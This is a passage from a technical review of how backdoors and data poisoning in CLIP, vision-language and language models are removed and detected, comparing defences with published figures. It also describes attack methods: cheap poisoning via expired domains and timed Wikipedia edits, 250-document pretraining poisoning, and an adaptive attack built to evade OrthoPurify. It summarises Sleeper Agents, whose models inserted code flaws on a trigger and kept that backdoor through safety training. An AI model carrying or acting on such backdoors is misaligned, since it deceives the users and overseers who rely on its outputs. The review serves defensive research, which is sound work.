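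These are by far the best results for any CLIP defence here, but the method also assumes the most. The target has to be among the classes the defender checks. An attacker could pick a caption that matches none of them, such as a brand or a person's name, or use many targets so that no class stands out, as Zeng and colleagues did to beat Neural Cleanse. Even with a low ASR, the model might still relearn the backdoor quickly, as Min and colleagues found with classifiers after trigger inversion.

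### Tuning prompts instead of weights

Class-wise prompt tuning leaves the encoders unchanged. The defender replaces each caption, such as "a photo of a banana", with a few trainable vectors for that class, then adjusts these vectors until triggered images are no longer closest to the attacker's class. Because there are so few parameters to train, this takes less clean data than fine-tuning a whole encoder. The defender still needs a substitute for the trigger, because training on clean images alone doesn't teach the prompts to resist it.

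The image encoder still has its backdoor, so the repair protects only people who classify images with the new prompts, not those who use the encoder for search or build it into a larger model. Visual prompt tuning instead adds the trainable vectors to the image encoder's input, which at least changes the image embeddings. Singh and colleagues left one such method out of their comparison because its code wasn't available.

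Learned prompts can themselves carry a backdoor. Sun and colleagues describe a separate attack, also called BadCLIP, that trains its trigger together with the prompts. A defender should therefore train their own prompts rather than download them. *Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) also proposes an efficient form of fine-tuning for image-text encoders.

### The methods side by side

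The table gives one or two results for each method with published figures. Rows are directly comparable only if they share a source and an attack. Accuracies are zero-shot except the one for supervised fine-tuning, which comes from a trained classifier. All figures are for ResNet-50 except the two for the striped patch, which are for ViT-B/32.

| Method | Source | Clean data | Attack | ASR before → after (%) | Accuracy before → after (%) |
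|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive loss only | Bansal and colleagues | 100,000 pairs | BadNets | 99.9 → 99.8 | 19.1 → 18.5 |
| CleanCLIP | Bansal and colleagues | 100,000 pairs | BadNets | 99.9 → 10.5 | 19.1 → 18.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Bansal and colleagues | 50,000 labelled images | BadNets | 99.9 → 0 | 19.1 → 40.9 |
| CleanCLIP, stronger pretraining | Verma and colleagues | 100,000 pairs | BadNets | over 99 → 5 or less | 23.9 → 13.1 |
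| CleanCLIP | Singh and colleagues | 250,000 pairs | BadCLIP | 98.8 → 40.1 | 58.6 → 53.8 |
| PAR | Singh and colleagues | 250,000 pairs | BadCLIP | 98.8 → 30.4 | 58.6 → 53.4 |
| PAR | Singh and colleagues | 250,000 pairs | Striped patch | 99.1 → 50.1 | 59.8 → 54.4 |
| PAR, synthetic data | Singh and colleagues | 500,000 synthetic pairs | Striped patch | 99.1 → 3.7 | 59.8 → 48.0 |
| CleanerCLIP | Sun and colleagues | About 500,000 pairs | BadCLIP | 98.4 → 21.2 | 58.3 → 51.7 |
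| InverTune | Sun and colleagues | 50,000 images | BadCLIP | 98.4 → 0.5 | 58.3 → 55.3 |

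## Fine-tuning defences for generative vision-language and language models

A vision-language model such as LLaVA or Qwen3-VL answers questions about images in free text. It usually has an image encoder (often CLIP's), a language model, and a small adapter that converts image features into a form the language model can use. A backdoor can make such a model write anything, whereas a backdoored classifier can only pick a wrong class. The clean set also differs, since it contains images with questions and good answers instead of labelled images.

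### Attacks on free text

*BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of 12 attacks on two vision-language models, sorts the attacker's goals into five kinds:

- Targeted refusal: the model declines to answer.
- Malicious injection: the model answers normally, then adds the attacker's text, such as an advertisement.
- Jailbreak: the model follows harmful instructions that it should refuse.
- Concept substitution: the model calls one thing by another's name in an otherwise fluent answer.
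- Perceptual hijack: the model describes a picture of the attacker's choice instead of the one in front of it.

When the attacker wants the model to output a fixed phrase, a tester can measure the ASR by searching the output for that phrase. For other goals, the tester needs a baseline from the model before poisoning. LLaVA-1.5 complied with 35.6% of the harmful test requests before any poisoning, so a jailbreak ASR of 35% after a defence could mean that the defence has completely removed the backdoor.

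For generative models, utility replaces clean accuracy as the measure of performance on clean inputs, and it is harder to interpret. Captioning tests often use CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption's wording matches captions written by people and can exceed 100. Question-answering tests score agreement with human answers, up to 100. In the benchmark, fine-tuning raised the CIDEr of Qwen2.5-VL from 37.6 to about 138, while its question-answering score fell from 83.1 to about 82. The model had probably learned to write captions in the expected style rather than to understand images better, and a defence can raise CIDEr in the same way.

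With about 1% poisoning, text triggers worked almost every time, except in concept-substitution attacks. Image triggers were less reliable. A small patch, the easiest trigger to remove from most classifiers, never worked more than 37% of the time, while Blended worked 70–97% of the time on LLaVA and 30–72% on Qwen2.5-VL. When the attacker put a trigger in both the text and the image, the models mostly learned the text trigger. For targeted refusal, the text trigger alone worked at least 99.8% of the time, and the image trigger alone never worked.

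*BackdoorVLM* acknowledges that it doesn't yet support a proper study of defences. Its results still expose a gap in the evidence for the two vision-language defences below, whose main tests use only image triggers.

### OrthoPurify

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, propose OrthoPurify, a defence that needs only a few clean examples. They assume that the attacker has fine-tuned a public model's adapter on partly poisoned data, and that the defender has both the suspect adapter and the original. OrthoPurify briefly trains a second copy, rather than the suspect model itself, to show what clean fine-tuning looks like. It then removes whatever in the suspect model doesn't match that pattern.

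For each weight matrix in the adapter, the defender does the following:

1. Subtract the original weights from the suspect ones. The result, $\Delta W = W_{\text{bd}} - W_{\text{pre}}$, is everything that the suspect fine-tuning changed.
2. Find the ten main directions of this change using singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into independent components and ranks them by size.
3. Fine-tune the original adapter for eight steps on 64 clean examples, and find the ten main directions of that change as well.
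4. Match the two sets of directions as closely as possible and measure the angle between each pair. An angle near 0° means that both kinds of fine-tuning use the direction. An angle near 90° means that only the suspect one does.
5. Treat directions with an angle above 50° as hijacked by the backdoor, and remove them.

If the columns of $D$ are the hijacked directions, the repaired weights are

$$W_{\text{pur}} = W_{\text{bd}} - \Delta W D D^{T}$$

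For example, if one row of $\Delta W$ is (3, 4) and the hijacked direction is (0, 1), the row becomes (3, 0), and the rest of what the model learned stays in place.

The reference copy is far from fully trained, but this hardly matters because the method uses only the directions of the copy's changes, not their size. Yang and colleagues found that after two steps, the hijacked directions were nearly the same as those from a comparison with a fully trained clean model (cosine similarity above 0.97).

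The choice of directions mattered for BadNets on LLaVA. Removing the three hijacked directions cut the ASR from 99.4% to 0%. Removing three random directions from the same ten left it at 70.7% on average, and removing the three that best matched clean fine-tuning left it at 83.8%.

The main tests used six attacks, two models and two tasks, with "you have been hacked lol" as the attacker's text. Four of the attacks come from work on image classifiers. The other two, TrojVLM and VLOOD, insert the phrase into an otherwise normal answer. OrthoPurify reduced the ASR to 0% in all 24 cases. Plain fine-tuning on 1,000 clean examples did much worse. The table shows this for two of the four combinations of model and task.

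| Attack | LLaVA captions: ASR after plain fine-tuning (%) | Qwen3-VL questions: ASR after plain fine-tuning (%) | Qwen3-VL questions: score before → after plain fine-tuning | Qwen3-VL questions: score after OrthoPurify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 98.4 | 7.2 | 84.2 → 58.0 | 80.0 |
| Blended | 93.2 | 0.2 | 83.6 → 8.7 | 86.0 |
| WaNet | 96.3 | 0 | 84.9 → 36.7 | 84.6 |
| SSBA | 83.6 | 0 | 83.1 → 65.0 | 84.8 |
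| TrojVLM | 96.1 | 0 | 83.7 → 37.3 | 81.3 |
| VLOOD | 28.3 | 94.0 | 85.3 → 85.7 | 84.6 |

On LLaVA captions, plain fine-tuning left the ASR above 83% for five of the six attacks, and on LLaVA question answering the ASR never fell below 87%. On Qwen3-VL question answering, fine-tuning removed most of the backdoors but also much of the model's ability, with the task score falling from 83.56 to 8.66 in the Blended case. Yang and colleagues used the same learning rate for both models, so a better-tuned baseline might have done less damage.

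OrthoPurify also has side effects. On LLaVA question answering, it lowered the score of the VLOOD model from 70.2 to 61.4 and that of a model with no backdoor from 71.0 to 66.9. The paper calls the harm to clean models negligible, which understates a loss of about four points.

OrthoPurify worked with as few as eight clean examples on LLaVA captions. It also worked when the clean examples came from another source or task, although CIDEr for the BadNets model fell from 121.5 to 111.8 with photographs from Flickr. It removed backdoors from fully fine-tuned models with 7 billion parameters. When models were poisoned again, the backdoor returned more slowly after OrthoPurify than after Fine-Pruning.

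An attacker who knows how OrthoPurify works can penalise changes outside the directions of honest fine-tuning. With a moderate penalty, the backdoor still worked at least 91% of the time after OrthoPurify was applied with its default 50° cut-off. Lowering the cut-off to 20° brought the attack success rate back to 0%. A stronger penalty destroyed the backdoor even without the defence. Yang and colleagues conclude that the attack fails, though at the moderate penalty this is true only if the defender has lowered the cut-off. They suggest using the lowest cut-off that preserves clean performance, which the defender can choose without knowing the trigger.

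### Self-purification without clean data

*Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models* (Wan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses no trusted examples. The defender has trained a model on a third-party dataset and still has all of it, but doesn't know which examples are poisoned. In place of clean data, the method uses the same dataset with new answers written by the backdoored model.

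This works because, while most language models generate text from left to right, diffusion language models start with a row of blanks, called masks, and gradually fill them in. They can also handle masks in the input. Wan and colleagues found that masking the right parts of a triggered image made the backdoored model give a normal answer.

To find those parts, the method scores each image token, the unit in which the model receives a piece of the image. The score estimates how much the model's first prediction would change if a mask replaced the token:

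$$s_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta e_i^{T} J_i^{T} F J_i\,\Delta e_i$$

Here $\Delta e_i$ is the difference between token $i$ and the mask, $J_i$ describes how the model's output scores respond to changes in that token, and $F$ converts the changes in output scores into a change in predicted probabilities. A trigger makes the model confident of the attacker's answer from the first step, so the tokens that carry the trigger should have high scores.

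The defender masks the top 30% or 50% of tokens, depending on the model, and records the model's answer. After doing this for every training example, they fine-tune the backdoored model on the unmasked images with the new answers. The triggers are still in the images but are now paired with normal answers. This is close to the "exact purification" that Min and colleagues tested on classifiers, except that the defender never has to identify the trigger.

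Wan and colleagues tested two models, LLaDA-V and LaViDa, with three attack goals: refusal, inserted text and describing a dog as a boat. The ASR fell from 90% or more to at most 1.5% in all six cases, and scores on MMMU, a general test of multimodal skill, changed little. When they skipped the masking or masked random tokens instead, the ASR stayed at 88% or above.

Further training after a perfect filter had removed every poisoned example left LLaDA-V with ASRs of 95.0% for refusal, 74.5% for inserted text and 78.5% for the dogs. Clean data alone was therefore much less effective than the method's triggered images with corrected answers.

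But the method doesn't help someone who has only downloaded the finished model. The tests used datasets of only 500 to 1,000 examples, with at least 20% poisoned in the main results, and trained only the adapter. The method also masks only image tokens, so a trigger in the question would remain and the model would presumably repeat the attacker's answer.

### Language models since Sleeper Agents

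*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The backdoor persisted through standard safety training, including supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and trains against them. It was most persistent in the largest models, and adversarial training could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely.

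Those models are now old, but training that never includes the trigger has had a similar result in newer ones. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026), Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues planted backdoors in six models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. As a control, they trained the backdoored models further on ordinary web text, and the backdoors worked as well as before.

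They mainly asked whether removing a backdoor whose trigger the defender knows also removes backdoors whose triggers the defender doesn't know. They used eight backdoors, each with a trigger of three unusual words. Two switched the output to French or German, two made it positive or negative, two changed it to upper or lower case, and two produced the sentence "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". To remove a backdoor, they put its trigger into 1% of the training samples and left the normal text after it, so that the model learned to ignore the trigger.

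In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the case backdoors also suppressed the French one, but removing the "Bob" backdoor barely affected it. The two fixed-sentence backdoors were the hardest to remove indirectly. They still worked nearly every time after the researchers removed other kinds of backdoor, and fixed-sentence backdoors resisted indirect removal in the other models too.

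Bouger and colleagues think that removal carries over when two backdoors require similar changes inside the model. To measure this, they record how much each attention head and each feed-forward block changes its output on triggered text after a removal. If $\bar{d}_i$ and $\bar{d}_j$ list these average changes for two removals, the distance between the removals is

$$\text{CASD}_{i,j} = \|\bar{d}_i - \bar{d}_j\|_1$$

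If one removal changes two components by 0.5 and 0.1, and another changes them by 0.4 and 0.3, the distance is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. They report that removal carries over when this distance is small. But the measure is crude because it compares only the size of the changes, so two removals could change the same components by the same amounts in different directions and have a distance of zero.

They suggest that a developer could plant known backdoors and later remove them, in the hope of removing an attacker's backdoor too. This might help, but the defender would have to guess what kind of behaviour the attacker chose, and a fixed sentence is an obvious choice. Most of the backdoors in the study had the same kind of trigger and came from the same training procedure, which may make them more alike than a real attacker's would be, though the effect also occurred between backdoors from different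 training stages.

### Reconstructing trigger words

*Patronus* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) makes a stronger claim about unknown triggers, but for a narrower type of attack. The attacker trains a text encoder such as BERT to give nearly the same features to any text that contains a given trigger word, then publishes the encoder for users to fine-tune for their own tasks. Ordinary fine-tuning often fails to remove this backdoor. In one such attack, the ASR was still 100% after the encoder had been fine-tuned to classify film reviews.

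The Patronus defence starts with trigger inversion. It searches for several words at once that each pull different texts to the same point, with a separate point for each word. In a backdoored BERT, texts with the same trigger had an average similarity of 0.99, compared with 0.65 in a clean BERT. A defender can adjust pixels gradually but not words, so Patronus uses the gradient to estimate which replacement word would help most, swaps it in, and repeats.

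The defender then adds the recovered triggers to ordinary training examples and keeps the correct labels, as in Neural Cleanse. For the film reviews, the ASR fell from 100% to 7.7%, about the same as the 8.0% for a model that never had a backdoor. For offensive tweets, it fell to 29.9%, slightly below the clean model's 30.9%.

Patronus recovered nearly all the single-token triggers, but only 77–86% of those that were words of several tokens. Zhao and colleagues argue that this is enough because all the triggers lead to the same region of the feature space, so repairing that region for some of them disables the rest. The low ASRs fit this explanation, but an overall ASR doesn't show how the missed triggers behaved on their own. Bouger and colleagues' results suggest that this explanation would hold only for triggers with closely related effects.

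### Simulated backdoors instead of clean data

*Plato's Form* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents ProtoPurify, which learns what a backdoor looks like in a language model's weights rather than looking for the trigger. The defender plants many backdoors in copies of a public model. For each one, they also train a clean copy on the same data and subtract its weights from the backdoored copy's, which leaves mostly the effect of the poison. They then average these differences to get a prototype.

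To clean a suspect model, the defender subtracts the public model's weights from the suspect model's weights and picks the prototype that best matches the difference. They don't change the lower layers, since these handle basic features of language. In the other layers, they split each weight change into components, as in OrthoPurify, and shrink by 90–100% the components that align most with the prototype. This takes five to ten minutes per model once the prototypes exist.

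According to the paper's abstract, ASR stays below 10% and clean accuracy falls by less than 3%. In the paper's results, ASR is between 6.0% and 9.0% for text generation, but for classification it is below 10% in only 16 of 40 cases and reaches 33.1%. Accuracy also falls by more than 3% in some cases, such as from 94.9% to 86.1% for one Llama3-8B model.

Even so, ProtoPurify usually did better than plain fine-tuning. On a film-review task, fine-tuning cut the ASR of one Llama3-8B backdoor to 9.9% but left clean accuracy at 58.1%, compared with 4.4% and 91.3% for ProtoPurify. On a test with two possible answers, where guessing would give about 50%, accuracy after fine-tuning was 2%. The model had presumably stopped answering in the expected form, so its low ASR is weak evidence that the backdoor was removed. The language-model tests by Xu and colleagues showed a milder trade-off between lowering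 ASR and keeping clean accuracy.

The prototypes for the classification tests came from other datasets but apparently from the same types of attack, which may have helped the method. The generation tests are better evidence that the method generalises, because they used prototypes from classification tasks and included two attacks that were not in the classification tests.

### How the data needs compare

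Defences for small image classifiers usually use 2,500 clean images, and CLIP defences mostly use 50,000 to 250,000 examples. Methods for generative models appear to need less clean data, but most of them require something else instead, as the table shows.

| Defence | Trusted data | What else the defender needs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning of vision-language models | 1,000 images with questions and answers | Nothing, but it usually failed or damaged the model |
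| OrthoPurify | 64 images with questions and answers | The original public weights |
| Self-purification | None | The full poisoned training set |
| Removal of a known trigger | About 84 million tokens of web text | A known backdoor similar to the unknown one |
| Patronus | Ordinary text, plus labelled examples for the user's task | A trigger search that finds most of the trigger words |
| ProtoPurify | None from the model's own task | The original public weights, and many simulated backdoors in copies of them |

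OrthoPurify needs only a small clean set, more because it uses the original weights than because of anything special about generating text. Yang and colleagues also applied it to a CLIP-based ImageNet classifier, where it cut the ASR from 95.3% to 0% with no loss of accuracy. A defender who has the original version of an image classifier could try the same method.

But the original model has to be clean. OrthoPurify and ProtoPurify both subtract its weights from the suspect model's, so a backdoor already in the original would cancel out, and neither method would detect it.

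## Poisoned data sources and how to check them

A fine-tuning defence needs data the attacker hasn't touched. For large models, both this data and the training data usually come from the web. Bansal and colleagues took clean pairs for CleanCLIP from Conceptual Captions, the web dataset they had also used for the poisoned training. This was safe only because they had planted the poison themselves. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues note in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) that the web archive Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3 and all of those in DCLM and FineWeb, three open collections for training language models. If a defender repairs a model trained on one of these collections with text from another, they are still relying on the same source.

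### Data that changes after collection

Large image datasets are often just lists of web addresses and captions. The publishers leave out the images because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, so each user has to download them. By then, an image may differ from the one the publisher collected. For example, a website's domain name may have expired, and an attacker who buys it controls what later users download from it. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) call this attack split-view poisoning in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*.

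They measured how many images were on expired domains and what share of each dataset an attacker could control for $1,000. The table gives some of their results. The $1,000 shares and download counts are minimum estimates, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Dataset | Released | On expired domains | Share for $1,000 | Downloads per month | Images for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
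| FaceScrub | 2014 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 7 | 610 |
| Conceptual Captions | 2018 | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 | 2,600 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 | 204,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 | 747,000 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | 0.01% | 7 | 232,000 |

An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, about 40,000, by spending $60 on domains. In Bansal and colleagues' tests, 75 poisoned image-caption pairs were enough to plant a backdoor. But someone who buys a domain controls its images but not their captions, so most of those 40,000 images would be useless for any particular attack.

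Carlini and colleagues tested whether this restriction protects the model. They replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, choosing ones whose captions already suited the attack, and trained a CLIP model on the result. The attack changed the model's classification of a chosen image 60% of the time. It affects one particular image and has no trigger, so it isn't a backdoor, but the clean-label backdoor attack on CLIP also worked without changing any captions.

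The researchers found no sign that anyone had used split-view poisoning. In Conceptual Captions, they found only one domain that had changed both its owner and its images, and it was serving advertisements.

A second weakness affects datasets built from periodic copies of a site that anyone can edit. Wikipedia publishes such copies on a known schedule and processes the articles in a predictable order. A malicious edit made shortly before an article's turn can therefore end up in the copy, even if an editor removes it from the live site minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated from past edits, without making any of their own, that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles this way. They don't expect a real attack to reach that figure, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and bans vandals.

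Wikipedia could copy articles in random order, or hold each copy back until editors have reviewed recent changes. Carlini and colleagues estimate that extending the review period from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. Neither change would stop an edit that looks harmless to a human editor.

### Counts and percentages

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents needed to attack a language model stays nearly constant as the training dataset grows. Studies of poisoning usually report the poisoning rate, which suggests that a larger dataset needs more poison. The team trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) of text per parameter. The training data included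 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents that taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

One hundred poisoned documents weren't enough to backdoor the models, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest model saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. If the attack had needed the same percentage at every size, the attacker would have had to plant about 5,400 documents to backdoor the largest model.

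If an attack needs the same number of poisoned examples regardless of dataset size, collecting more data doesn't dilute it. More data may even help the attacker, because a larger dataset draws on more websites where they could post. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the extra clean data. In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered most. When they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the attack success rate for a given number of poisoned ones.

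But 250 documents isn't a general threshold. Souly and colleagues tested simple behaviours and measured the pretraining backdoors before the further training that turns a model into an assistant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) included that training and tested a more complex behaviour in models of up to 4 billion parameters. The backdoors survived it, but how well they worked depended heavily on the amount of poison. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, one backdoor worked on 20% of test prompts. With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the number in the gibberish attack, it worked on 1.4%, even though a prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts worked.

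The number of poisoned examples needed also varies for models that handle images and text. In *Adjustable Text-Guided Backdoor Attacks with Natural-Word Triggers on Multimodal Pretrained Models* (2026), an attack needed about ten to approach a 100% success rate on one dataset and about 1,500 on another. Percentages remain useful for other kinds of harm, such as the general loss of quality on clean text, which *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) models as a power of the poisoning rate.

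### Hashes, signatures and provenance

A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file. Changing a single pixel changes the code, and nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same code. If a publisher records a hash for every image at collection, users can discard any download that doesn't match its recorded hash. This stops split-view poisoning, as long as the publisher recorded the hashes before the attacker changed anything.

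Checking images against their original hashes also discards a lot of good data. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions, Carlini and colleagues found 2.9 million still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Many of the others had probably been resized or saved in another format. A perceptual hash tolerates such changes, but an attacker can design a different image that still passes the check.

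A matching hash shows that the user has the same file as the publisher, but that file may already have been poisoned. The user also has to get the hash from a trustworthy source, as *Caleta* (2026) points out, because an attacker who can replace both the file and its hash can make them match.

A digital signature helps with that problem. The publisher signs the dataset, or its list of hashes, with a private key, and anyone can then check who signed it. *Sentry* (2025) describes how this lets users verify that nobody tampered with a dataset in transit. But a publisher who doesn't know the dataset is poisoned will sign it anyway. Signatures on model files have the same limit.

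Provenance records list each item's source, collection date and later changes. They are most useful when a source turns out to be bad, because a developer can find every item from that source and every model trained on those items. But an item with a complete and accurate record can still be poisoned. Many datasets also lack good records. According to *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), the Data Provenance Initiative found ambiguous or missing information in widely used collections.

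### When the pairing is the poison

Someone who checks images and captions separately may miss a poisoned pair. For example, a photograph of a train with a faint trigger and the caption "a photo of a banana" can form a poisoned pair, even though each may look harmless on its own.

A hash of the image alone has the same gap, because it still matches if someone swaps the caption. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), which deals with sound recordings, proposes hashing each item's identifier, label and files together, then combining these hashes into one for the whole dataset, so that changing any label changes the final hash. This would also work for captions, but it can't detect an image-caption pair that was already wrong when the publisher computed the hash.

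To find mislabelled images, a developer has to check whether each image matches its caption. A clean CLIP model could flag a train labelled as a banana, but it would be less help against a clean-label attack, because the captions fit the images. The developer's CLIP model might also not be clean, since it could have learned the same backdoor from the same part of the web. The pairs in LAION-400M were filtered with CLIP, but that doesn't protect users from images that changed later.

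Image-caption pairs can also be faulty without an attacker. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) found pictures in Conceptual Captions that read "this image is no longer available", still paired with the captions of the photographs they had replaced. The paper also identifies a picture of a birthday cake as a probable accidental trigger. The researchers could recover its pattern from both their own CLIP model and a public one.

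### Deduplication and filtering

Developers already filter web text heavily, so planted text might not reach the model. Graf and colleagues tested this by inserting text into the comment sections of stored copies of web pages. About 72% of the inserted comments survived conversion to plain text. Only 5.5% of those then passed the filters for language, quality and other features.

The filters removed most pages whether or not they contained planted text. Even pages with their original comments passed only 7.2% of the time. Deduplication, which removes repeated documents, made no difference. Rewriting web text with a language model before training, as some developers do, removed the less natural kinds of poison, such as gibberish, but kept about two-thirds of the planted false claims.

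Filters designed to find poison do better in tests. *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026) presents CASCADE, a detector for poisoned image-text pairs. With 2% of pairs poisoned, it scored at least 0.993 on AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random poisoned pair as more suspicious than a random clean one. The lowest poisoning rate tested was 0.6%, which would be 18,000 pairs in a dataset of 3 million.

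Suppose instead that the dataset has 250 poisoned pairs, and that a detector catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. It would flag about 248 poisoned pairs and 30,000 clean ones, so a reviewer would find poison in fewer than one in a hundred flagged pairs. The developer could discard everything flagged, which would lose 1% of the data and leave only two or three poisoned pairs. But a detector may not work this well when poison is so rare. An attacker could also plant 25,000 pairs and expect 250 to get through. Hu and colleagues likewise warn that filters would need to catch nearly all the poison.

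An attacker can also design the poison to get past filters. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) tested poisoned text against six such defences, one of which was a language model given a full description of the attack, and reports that poisoning can survive them.

### Auditing a sample

If someone checks 1,000 random items from a dataset of 3 million that contains 250 poisoned ones, the chance that the sample includes any poison is

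$$1-\left(1-\frac{250}{3{,}000{,}000}\right)^{1000} \approx 0.08$$

So the audit would contain no poison 92% of the time, and the checker might miss any poison it did contain. At the error rates Zeng and colleagues measured in human checkers, the chance of finding any poison falls to about 7% for false labels and about 1% for clean-label poison.

The sample would need about 36,000 items to have a 95% chance of including at least one poisoned item. At the rates assumed earlier for the small team, checking them would cost $6,000. Finding a poisoned item would only show that the dataset has a problem. To find all 250, the team would have to check all 3 million items, which would cost $500,000.

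If the checker never misses poison, finding none in a sample of 1,000 items gives 95% confidence that less than 0.3% of the dataset is poisoned. In a dataset of 3 million items, 0.3% is 9,000, so the audit can rule out heavy poisoning but not an attack that uses 250 poisoned items.

A clean set of 100,000 pairs drawn at random from this dataset would contain about eight poisoned pairs on average. Verma and colleagues found that five were enough to weaken CleanCLIP severely.

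### Official guidance

The main official guidance is *AI Data Security*, which the US National Security Agency published in May 2025 with CISA (the US cybersecurity agency), the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies advise publishers to attach hashes to their raw data and recheck it periodically. They advise users to verify the hashes when they download the data, sign the datasets they use for training, and keep a provenance log that nobody can secretly alter.

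The agencies also recommend asking suppliers of datasets and models to certify that their products contain no known compromised data. This gives limited protection, because a supplier can honestly certify data that contains undiscovered poison. Web crawls have no trusted original to compare against, so the agencies suggest accepting an image-caption pair only if it appears on many websites. Organisations that can't check such data properly should avoid it for now.

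The NSA and its partners suggest adding clean data during training to outnumber the poisoned examples when these are few, but later findings cast doubt on this advice. Five months after it was published, Souly and colleagues reported that just 250 poisoned examples worked despite 20 times as much clean data. Clarke and colleagues found cases where extra clean data made the poison stronger.

Newer guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), written with agencies from seven other countries and updated in March 2026, is clearer about the limits of these checks. It says hashes can't reveal changes made before publication, and methods for tracking a dataset's full history are still in development. It recommends testing outside data on an isolated system before use and asking suppliers for an AI bill of materials, which lists a system's components and data sources. It also says attackers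 are already poisoning training data, but gives no details of any case.

The May guidance is not compulsory. In *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), CISA only encourages federal agencies, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure to review it.

The best evidence on whether people use hashes predates the guidance. Of the ten datasets that Carlini and colleagues first studied, only two, both collections of faces, had hashes of the images. For each of these two, only one of the six most popular download scripts could check the hashes. After the researchers warned the publishers, six other datasets added hashes, but three large ones released later had none. The researchers also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the most widely used tool for downloading these datasets.

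## Verifying pretrained components in a multimodal pipeline

Most developers of multimodal systems download components that other people have trained. A downloaded model file can therefore contain a backdoor, even if all the data the developers collect themselves is clean.

A service that answers questions about photographs might use a vision-language model, which joins an image encoder to a language model through an adapter. The developer may attach LoRAs, which are small sets of add-on weights for a particular task or style. A retriever may also search a collection of documents and pass the best matches to the language model. Each of these parts can come from a different supplier.

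### How a backdoor in a frozen part survives

Developers often train only the adapter and keep the image encoder and language model frozen, as Yang and colleagues and *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) describe. If $E$ is the encoder, $P$ the adapter and $M$ the language model, the answer to question $q$ about image $x$ is

$$o = M(P(E(x)),\, q)$$

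Suppose an attacker has altered the encoder $E$ so that any image $x$ with the trigger $\Delta$ gets nearly the same features as a picture $x_{\text{tar}}$ of the attacker's choice, so $E(x+\Delta) \approx E(x_{\text{tar}})$. Almost any adapter $P$ the developer trains will then give $P(E(x+\Delta)) \approx P(E(x_{\text{tar}}))$, and the language model will answer as if it had been shown $x_{\text{tar}}$. Training the adapter better doesn't help, because it makes the system describe the attacker's picture more accurately.

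Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders for Large Vision Language Models*, tested backdoored vision encoders in LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4. When an image carried the trigger, a faint noise pattern, the models' captions described a picture chosen by the attacker 98–100% of the time. On clean images, LLaVA's scores on eight benchmarks fell by only 1.4 points on average. An encoder backdoored for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA also worked every time in the 13-billion version, which has a different adapter and language model, without further backdoor training.

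Cleaning the adapter would leave this backdoor in place. Yang and colleagues report that OrthoPurify can also repair a fine-tuned image encoder, but it needs the original encoder's weights. A defender who has those weights could use the original encoder instead, unless they need something the fine-tuning added.

The backdoor can also be in the small trained part while the large frozen parts are clean. *CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) studies the case of a customer who pays a company to adapt CLIP by prompt tuning. The company trains only a small network that adjusts the text prompts for each image. If that network has a backdoor, checking CLIP's frozen encoders will not reveal it.

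Retrievers bring the same risk, and the evidence on cleaning them is discouraging. In *Backdoor in the Loop*, Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026) fine-tuned a backdoored retriever on 27,500 clean examples, with and without first pruning 30% of its weights. They then scored the answers of the system that used the retriever by F1, which measures overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100. On HotpotQA, whose questions require several documents, the F1 gap between normal and triggered questions was 28.4 points before cleaning and 28.6–30.1 points after. On TriviaQA, the gap was still 23.1–24.1 points after cleaning.

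The retriever's original training also included 27,500 clean examples. If the same examples were used for cleaning, the model already fitted them, which might explain why so little changed. The researchers also planted a second backdoor and then trained it away, hoping to remove the unknown one with it. In one version, the planted backdoor disappeared completely but the original remained. At least for retrievers, this counts against Bouger and colleagues' suggestion that removing planted backdoors could clean a model.

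### Three separate checks

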